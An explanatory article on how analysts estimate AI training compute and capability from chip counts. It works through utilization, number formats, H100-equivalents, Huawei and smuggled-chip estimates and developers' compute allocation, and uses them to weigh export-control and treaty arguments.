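# How reliable are estimates that turn AI chip counts into AI capabilities?

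## The calculation from chips to capability, and who relies on it

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and specialized chips do nearly all of it. Factories make these chips, companies sell them and customs officers can stop them at a border, so they are much easier to observe than what a future model will be able to do. People who write about AI policy therefore often count chips and estimate from the count what AI their owner could build.

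*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy*, a January 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a typical argument from chip counts to capability. The US government had just agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China its H200, a strong chip but no longer its best. The rule capped exports of each type of chip at half of what US customers had bought. The paper put the cap at almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent and concluded that this much computing power is "sufficient to train models matching or exceeding current American frontier models", meaning the most capable models of the time.

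CNAS explains in some detail how it arrived at the number of chips, but for the step from chips to models it gives only comparisons. The chips would have twice the capacity of the world's largest data center and close to that of everything OpenAI had deployed worldwide at the end of 2025. CNAS does not state how many of the chips would be used for a single model, for how long, or at what fraction of their rated speed. It also does not state what training methods and data the Chinese developers would have, or how much computation a frontier model needs. Without these details, the argument depends on the comparison with OpenAI, which implies that if OpenAI can build frontier models with that many chips, someone else can too. That may well be right, but OpenAI is one company and the cap applies to a country, whose developers would divide the chips among themselves. They would also have to run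 the chips about as efficiently as OpenAI does and know about as much about training.

The cap also set only a maximum, and actual sales could be lower. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Two routes to training compute

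The missing steps begin with simple arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, which differs from FLOP as speed differs from distance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

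Their example is a simplified one, since it has the chip working at its peak all week. In a real training run chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of peak speed that goes into useful work on the model is called utilization, and for large runs it is typically 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a database of AI models that this research group maintains. With utilization included, the formula is:

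training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as the common yardstick in this field. Each has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. (That is the speed for numbers stored in 16 bits, without the doubling that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero; the usual label is "dense 16-bit".) Suppose the cluster trains one model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilization:

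100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Because the formula only multiplies, an error in any one term changes the result by the same proportion. Cutting the run to 45 days or the cluster to 50,000 chips would halve the compute. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the same calculation works for the CNAS figure. If all 890,000 chips worked on one model for 90 days at 40% utilization, they would deliver about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. A tenth of them working for 30 days at 30% would deliver about 7 × 10^25. The two results differ by a factor of 40, even though the number of chips exported is the same.

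There is a second route, which ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model itself requires. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about 4 more. Hence:

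training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) sets out both routes in its guidelines for AI developers. As an example, it calculates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only these active parameters. By the same arithmetic, the cluster of 100,000 H100s could train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 51 trillion tokens.

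When both numbers are known, Epoch AI prefers this second route, because the chip route usually forces the estimator to assume a utilization. Utilization measurements are scarce, and only 22 models in Epoch AI's analysis of why training compute has grown had even an estimate. But the second route requires an existing model whose developer has published its parameter and token counts. OpenAI did not publish them for GPT-4, so Epoch AI's figure relies on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. Its database labels the figure speculative, which allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction. Chips that nobody has bought yet have no parameters or tokens to count. Arguments about export policy are nearly always about such chips, so they depend on the weaker method.

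### What counts as training

Anyone using either formula also has to decide which stages of training to count. Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the much older stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the other techniques in use as mostly harnessing the intelligence that this one simple process creates. The second stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. During post-training, a model learns to follow instructions, write code and reason through a problem at length.

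When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took up 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, so it mattered little then whether the rest was counted, but it matters more now. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, though part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered. Epoch AI and its coauthors argue that spending the same compute on more pretraining would hardly have raised the score. A FLOP of reasoning training can therefore add much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, and a single compute total doesn't show the difference.

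The standard practice is to add the two stages and leave out everything else. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count pretraining alone, partly because the later stage then added only about 1% in most cases. The European Commission asks developers to count nearly all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer has another model write 100 practice texts and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the texts are publicly available. But the Commission does not count the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose answers a smaller one learns to imitate, which is a common way to make small models more capable. These choices can noticeably change the total. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the artificial training text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI.

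### From compute to capability

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. A developer can therefore train a few small models and estimate how well a far larger one will predict text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

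A scaling law holds for one way of training. When researchers find better methods or better data, the curve shifts and reaching the same loss takes less compute. Training compute therefore has to be converted to effective compute by multiplying it by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the H100 cluster's 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, used with methods a year newer than the reference, amount to about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Other estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 times, an older figure for pretraining, to the 16–60 times that MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives for developers catching up with a level that others have already reached.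 Anyone who compares two sides by their chips without considering algorithms is in effect assuming that both have the same ones.

The last step is to estimate what a model can do from its effective compute. Heim and Koessler note that lower loss tends to go with greater ability. But policy arguments are usually about specific abilities, such as finding security flaws in software or doing the work of an AI researcher, and no scaling law for text prediction predicts these directly. Heim and Koessler think effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute does but is much harder to measure. They call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

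### Who relies on the calculation

Arguments about export controls use the whole calculation, from chip counts to national capability. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from the same 890,000 chips as CNAS and concludes that they would seriously boost China's frontier AI. It estimates that 280,000 H200s would match the Chinese developer DeepSeek's hardware to that of Colossus 2, a data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, as of March 2026. Whether DeepSeek's models would then match xAI's is a separate question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* does draw a conclusion about capability, for China as a whole. It estimates that a million H200s would raise the compute China installs in 2026 by 250%, and concludes that the rule would let China's AI industry close the gap with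 the United States.

Compute thresholds apply midway through the calculation, at training compute. Above a set amount, a law treats a model differently. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) takes two examples, the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the US AI Diffusion Framework. Developers can estimate training compute with little difficulty because they know their own chips and training times, and the European Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. It is less certain that the models above a threshold are the dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as an initial filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The US framework, which the Trump administration has since dropped, used its threshold for more than filtering. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, it limited chip exports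 to try to keep a middle tier of countries at least a generation behind a frontier set at 10^26 FLOP.

Proposals for international agreements to limit AI use the calculation in reverse. They start with a capability that nobody should reach unsupervised, estimate the compute it would take, and derive the number of chips that a party may hold or run without inspection. With the assumptions used for the H100 cluster, 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 8,000 running for a year. If the capability takes less compute than estimated, the permitted number is too high. backslashN, an anonymous writer, raised this worry in *backslashN's Shortform* in December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. The post pointed to a proposal called Plan A, which would let developers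 publish new algorithms on the ground that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. That justification fails if small, uninspected clusters are large enough.

### Rankings, ratios and levels

How much error an argument can tolerate depends on its conclusion. Some arguments only need to show which of two parties has more computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that the Chinese company Huawei will make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output would have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The 2027 estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 50 to change the ranking.

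A ratio measures how far apart the parties are, and it is more sensitive to error. Factors that both sides share do cancel out, so if both run their chips at the same utilization, the ratio is the same at 30% as at 50%. Errors that affect only one side remain. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that without exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China. The range comes entirely from whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated by their speed with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, since chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. The choice hardly matters for policy when the lead is that large. But under the same estimate, unrestricted H200 exports would cut the advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt the 4-bit format. A 6.7-fold lead is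 worth about a year of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's rate, while at 1.2 a further error of 25% would put China ahead.

Claims about an absolute level are the most vulnerable because their errors don't cancel out. Claiming that a stock of chips suffices for a frontier model, or that a cluster below a certain size is safe to leave alone, requires knowing every term in the formula, the algorithms, and the amount of compute at which the capability appears. The CNAS claim is of this type, but it has some protection because the chips only have to meet a minimum, so a large enough surplus can absorb a large error. A treaty limit has no such protection, because setting it too high permits what the treaty was meant to stop, and setting it too low forbids a great deal of harmless computing.

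## Counting the chips and converting them to a common unit

No public register records the number of chips, which is the first term in the formula. Outsiders estimate it from information collected for other purposes, such as a chipmaker's accounts, a data center's power supply or customs statistics. Converting any of these into a number of chips requires assumptions, which cause most of the error.

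### Counting from company accounts

The best public counts start from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, combines revenue with estimated chip prices. Revenue of $10 billion at an average price of $40,000 means 250,000 chips, but if the average price was really $30,000, it means 333,000. Nvidia's chips are easier to count than most companies' because Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products and has disclosed shipments of its last two main generations, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and Blackwell. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, mainly for its own use, so the price used for them is what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. The count of Amazon's Trainium chips is the least certain. The large data centers that house them set a minimum, but few analysts track the chips.

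Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges, which should contain the true number nine times out of ten, run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. The ranges don't account for smaller chipmakers, which the database leaves out, or for worn-out chips, which it doesn't subtract, but sales are growing so fast that neither should change the total much. The larger problem, also not reflected in the ranges, is that the database counts delivered chips, which may not be running yet.

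That delay can matter more than the error in the sales figures. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running by then if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, but only 12 million if it takes two. The gap is this large because the world's stock tripled in 2025. The evidence on the delay is thin. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year that it took weeks. But Nvidia may also record a sale well before a company like CoreWeave receives the chips, for instance when it sells to a server manufacturer.

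Sales figures show who bought the chips, but the buyers are often not the users. Google owned about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly everything they used. For a company that rents, the best evidence is its own statements about electricity. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The conversion depends on an assumption about which chips OpenAI was using, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, while its estimated computing power more than quadrupled. A second calculation, based on reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, gives a similar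 result. Neither estimate includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, which might add a quarter to the total.

Google DeepMind has made no comparable disclosure, and Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company, so the range for DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 million to 2.5 million. The range for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is narrower, from 551,000 to 700,000, because most of its chips are in two data centers that outsiders have studied closely.

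### One unit for different chips

The total number of chips is a poor measure of computing power when the chips are of different types. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings. Shipments rose about 65% from the previous quarter, but the computing power shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because a larger share of the chips were a faster type.

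Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each and Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76. The choice of 8 bits needs care because chips can also calculate with 16-bit and sometimes 4-bit numbers, and shorter numbers trade precision for speed.

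Take again the cluster of 100,000 H100s that trains one model for 90 days at 40% utilization. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the total came to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The chip's 8-bit peak is twice as high, about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the total doubles with it:

100,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The cluster's total computation is twice as high when calculated with 8-bit speeds as with 16-bit speeds, though the chips, hours and electricity are the same. The right total depends on which format the developer uses in training, and outsiders often don't know that. According to Epoch AI, the major developers now widely use 8-bit numbers in training. The cluster counts as 100,000 H100-equivalents in either case, because the unit is a ratio of speeds. Mistaking a total calculated with 8-bit speeds for a 16-bit total doubles the result.

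The ratio between two chips' speeds stays the same only if both gain equally from shorter numbers. They usually do, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. The B300 is an exception, since its peak 4-bit speed is 1.35 × 10^16 operations per second, about 2.7 times its 8-bit speed. In a 2026 report on Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI uses a different conversion that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers. Applied to the B300's 4-bit speed, this conversion makes the chip worth 3.4 H100s instead of 2.5. Two totals labeled "H100-equivalents" can therefore differ by more than a third for the same chips.

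Even with the number format settled, an H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed. After the first US export controls of October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but Nvidia slowed its links to other chips to comply with the rule. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts each H800 as a full H100-equivalent, which ignores the slower links. For Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, the unit can be too low. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has a fast connection to its memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. Using the 224,000 figure to estimate how many users these chips could serve would give a number several times too low.

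H100-equivalents also leave out differences in software and in how chips are linked. The software developers need to use Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A Huawei chip therefore probably delivers a smaller share of its rated speed than an Nvidia chip does. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking 384 chips into a single fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks.

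### Memory, links and the work of running models

The unit works worst for inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, can perform 10^15 8-bit operations per second, has 144 gigabytes of memory and reads 4,000 gigabytes from it per second. Suppose it runs a model with 100 billion parameters, all active and each stored in 8 bits, so that the model fills 100 gigabytes. To write one token, the chip has to read every parameter from memory, which takes 25 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at 2 operations per parameter, takes 0.2 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would barely reduce the time per token.

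Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for every user's text, and these grow with the length of the text. In the example, 44 gigabytes remain for them. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, fill this space quickly because they accumulate documents, program code and their own earlier steps. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes 8,000 tokens of input for an ordinary request and 25,000 or 128,000 for agents. Once the memory is full, the chip can't take on more users, however much arithmetic speed it has left. Engineers call this the memory capacity wall. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for agents, a chip can then be using little of either its arithmetic speed or its memory speed. Spreading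 the model over several chips leaves more memory free on each, until the links between the chips become the next limit.

This is why Epoch AI introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents the index, which compares chips by their speed, their memory and the links between chips. Li combined the index with the sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times, while computing power in 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6 times. The chips could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work per unit of computing power as a year before.

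Newer systems have improved more in memory and links than in 8-bit speed. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, for example, link 72 chips, compared with eight in a typical H100 server. A rack can spread one copy of a large model over all its chips and use the remaining memory for users' texts. Epoch AI counts 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's supply measured by speed.

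The figure of 4.6 applies to agents, and shorter requests would put less load on memory. It is a poor guide to pretraining, in which chips process large amounts of text together and arithmetic is much closer to being the limit. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because the model writes its attempts token by token, as it does for a user. H100-equivalents therefore become a worse measure of what a stock of chips can train as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training run.

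### Huawei's output

Chinese chips are much harder to count because Huawei, the largest maker, does not report its chip sales as Nvidia does. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 in 2025. If this is right, the official limit was too low by a factor of four.

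The low figure may have come from looking only at Chinese factories. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. An estimate of China's own manufacturing capacity would have missed every chip assembled from that stock. The count also depends on the definition of a chip. A 910C contains two pieces of processor silicon in one package, so counting the pieces gives twice the number of finished chips.

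Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on the supply of memory, the scarcest part. The fast memory that AI chips normally use, stacked in layers beside the processor, is in short supply in China. The remaining foreign stock and what Huawei smuggled in 2025 would be enough for about 430,000 more 910Cs. Chinese-made fast memory would supply about 240,000 of the new 950DT, and newly smuggled memory another 80,000. The other 750,000 chips in the 1.5 million total are the 950PR, a simpler version with slower memory that is easier to get.

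That total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report on what Huawei expects to ship, but this is weak support because the two may not be independent. Half of the total, 750,000 chips, comes from a press report on Huawei's plans, and that figure and the *Journal*'s may both come from the same company targets. The memory supply shows only that production on this scale is possible. Still, even a large error would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. The 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents estimated for Nvidia's 2026 output. The ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei put the share at 6%. If the estimate were too low by a factor of four, as the Commerce Department's seems to have been, the share would be about 15%.

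### Counting from satellite images

Satellite images can be used to check company figures. Chips turn all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is visible on the data center's roof. Cottier and Bye used this method on Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They identified the type, size and number of the cooling units on four completed buildings and calculated that the units could cool 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They left out the northern part of the site, where the buildings have too few cooling towers for AI chips.

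Satellite images showed signs of operation at three of the four buildings. In some images the fans of the cooling towers have colored ghosts, a sign that they were turning as the satellite passed, and in one there seems to be water vapor above a tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's entry in a directory of data centers, lowers the power estimate for the three buildings to 170 megawatts because only about 76% of the rack space in the district is reportedly in use.

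No image shows which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye used the estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips reach a data center four months after they are sold. They estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together they amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, or about 3% to 12% across the range if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to start up in December 2026, which should bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents.

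The satellite method is thus only partly independent of the sales data, and it gives a wider range than most sales estimates. Its results also depend heavily on knowing the type of chip. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's disclosed power and estimated computing power imply about 1.1. Applying the American figure to a Chinese building such as Horinger would overestimate its computing power by a factor of about two.

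The method is much weaker when applied to a whole country. Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). Their own building-by-building count of more than 1,000 facilities, made for the research firm SemiAnalysis, totals over 24 gigawatts. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that could power 11 million H100-equivalents, several times as many as anyone thinks China has. Most of the capacity must therefore be serving ordinary computing or standing empty.

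### Smuggled chips and China's total

Smugglers hide their sales, so estimators rely on court cases, press reports and contradictions in trade statistics. Between April 2024 and June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips, but not proof of it. The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical of AI servers. At those prices, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 21,000 to 40,000 servers, with an unknown number of chips in each. The method covers only one route, and it works only when one of the two countries records the goods honestly.

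To estimate the total, analysts have used simulations. They assign a range to each unknown, draw a random value from every range, and repeat this many thousands of times to see how much the results vary. CNAS's simulation for 2024 gave a median of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. The top of that range is about 45 times the bottom. A similar simulation by ChinaTalk for 2025 gave 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000.

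The narrower range for 2025 reflects the ranges that ChinaTalk put into its simulation and doesn't mean that smuggling had become easier to observe. While ChinaTalk was working on the estimate, news broke of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. This one case raised the median by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, and another news story may well move it as much.

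ChinaTalk adds smuggled chips to the other ways in which China obtains computing power:

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
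| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The largest item, chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, mainly in Southeast Asia, is also among the least certain. The big American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their capacity serves Chinese customers. The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends. All four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much, so if their errors are independent, the true 90% range is narrower. But ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten. A colleague who started from the computing power needed to train and run China's models also arrived at about 2.8 million, which is somewhat reassuring.

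Without the chips abroad, the total is about 1.8 million, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, similarly find from import data that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The two counts aren't fully independent, however, because ChinaTalk took many of its figures from Epoch AI. In a comment on the article, a reader cited a source independent of both, a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI computing power as 1.59 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. The reader didn't specify the number format. The figure equals 1.6 million H100s if it is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to the count of chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit arithmetic.

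## Estimating how many of the chips train one model, and for how long

Calculating training compute requires the number of chips that train one model and the time they spend on it. A total such as ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China includes neither. Many companies share a country's chips, and each company needs a large part of its share to serve users and run experiments. Its largest training run uses some of the remaining chips for a few months.

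### The leading developers' share

The most detailed figures on who uses AI chips are for five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta. These five probably have more computing power than any other developers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they used less than half of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 10–15%.

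Some of the remaining chips belong to the same parent companies but do other work. Google says about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to customers and runs Google's models for them. Outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that about half of Meta's went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Chips at other companies probably run smaller developers' language models, or models for images, biology and robotics.

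In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for each of the five, with medians of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world's operating chips if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and 51% if they take two quarters. Nobody has measured this delay well, so it is unclear whether the five used less than half.

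The evidence can be very indirect, as it is for Anthropic. The figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) offers several explanations, including that Anthropic uses cheaper chips and that much of its capacity arrived late in the year. The data centers that Amazon runs for Anthropic provide a check. One in Indiana and probably another in Mississippi supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents many other chips.

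The chips also train many large models a year. Kumar and Manning forecast that from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 models a year will have training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run to date.

### How a developer divides its chips

Within a company, chips serve users, run experiments, generate training data and carry out the final training run that produces the released model. The fullest public breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports on documents for investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference. It also booked $1 billion for research compute, one installment of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D), about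 three-quarters of the $6.8 billion total.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went into final runs by estimating the cost of each model that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, it estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Epoch AI thinks each of these three ranges has an 80% chance of containing the true value. The estimate of the number of chips is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona.

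Multiplying the three middle values gives about $400 million for GPT-4.5's final run. The low values give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, which would still be less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. The other final runs were probably much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper figure would cost about $70 million at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to research and experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other developers.

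The total is less certain than it looks. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and they presumably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own products. If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over four years, R&D compute would be $7 billion instead of $5 billion, and the final runs would be an even smaller share of it. The method also counts final runs only for models that OpenAI released or announced, so a large failed run would be counted as research. The reported figures don't list data generation separately, and it is presumably part of the $5 billion.

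Experiments take so many chips because developers test new methods on smaller models before using them in a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Among the improvements that took substantial compute, the amount used for development has doubled every year.

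The split of compute between R&D and serving users varies by company and year. OpenAI's was about even in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports figures for the first half of 2026 from the company's own filing for its stock market listing.

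| Company and period | Compute spending | R&D | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | most | less than a third |

An outsider who assumes that 60% of a company's compute goes to R&D will therefore probably not be far wrong. The share of R&D compute that goes into one final run is much harder to guess.

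Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify, which would make it useful in any agreement to slow AI development. Anthropic has also published figures for its own R&D compute. In the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6% of it and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If R&D used two-thirds of Anthropic's total compute that week, these shares would be 4% and 8% of the total. An outsider still can't tell from these percentages how much compute went into training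 the next Claude model, which the formula needs.

One week may also be unrepresentative, because Anthropic meets daily to decide how much compute each use gets, according to the newsletter post *Anthropic is Winning*. But the company's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in an interview that model development always keeps a minimum amount of compute, even when that makes it harder to serve customers, according to Podcast Digest's summary, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

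### How long a run lasts

GPT-4.5's training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. OpenAI could have used five times as much training compute by running the same chips for 20 months instead of four. Developers don't do this because a shorter run that starts later can overtake a very long one.

It would have better methods and better hardware. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

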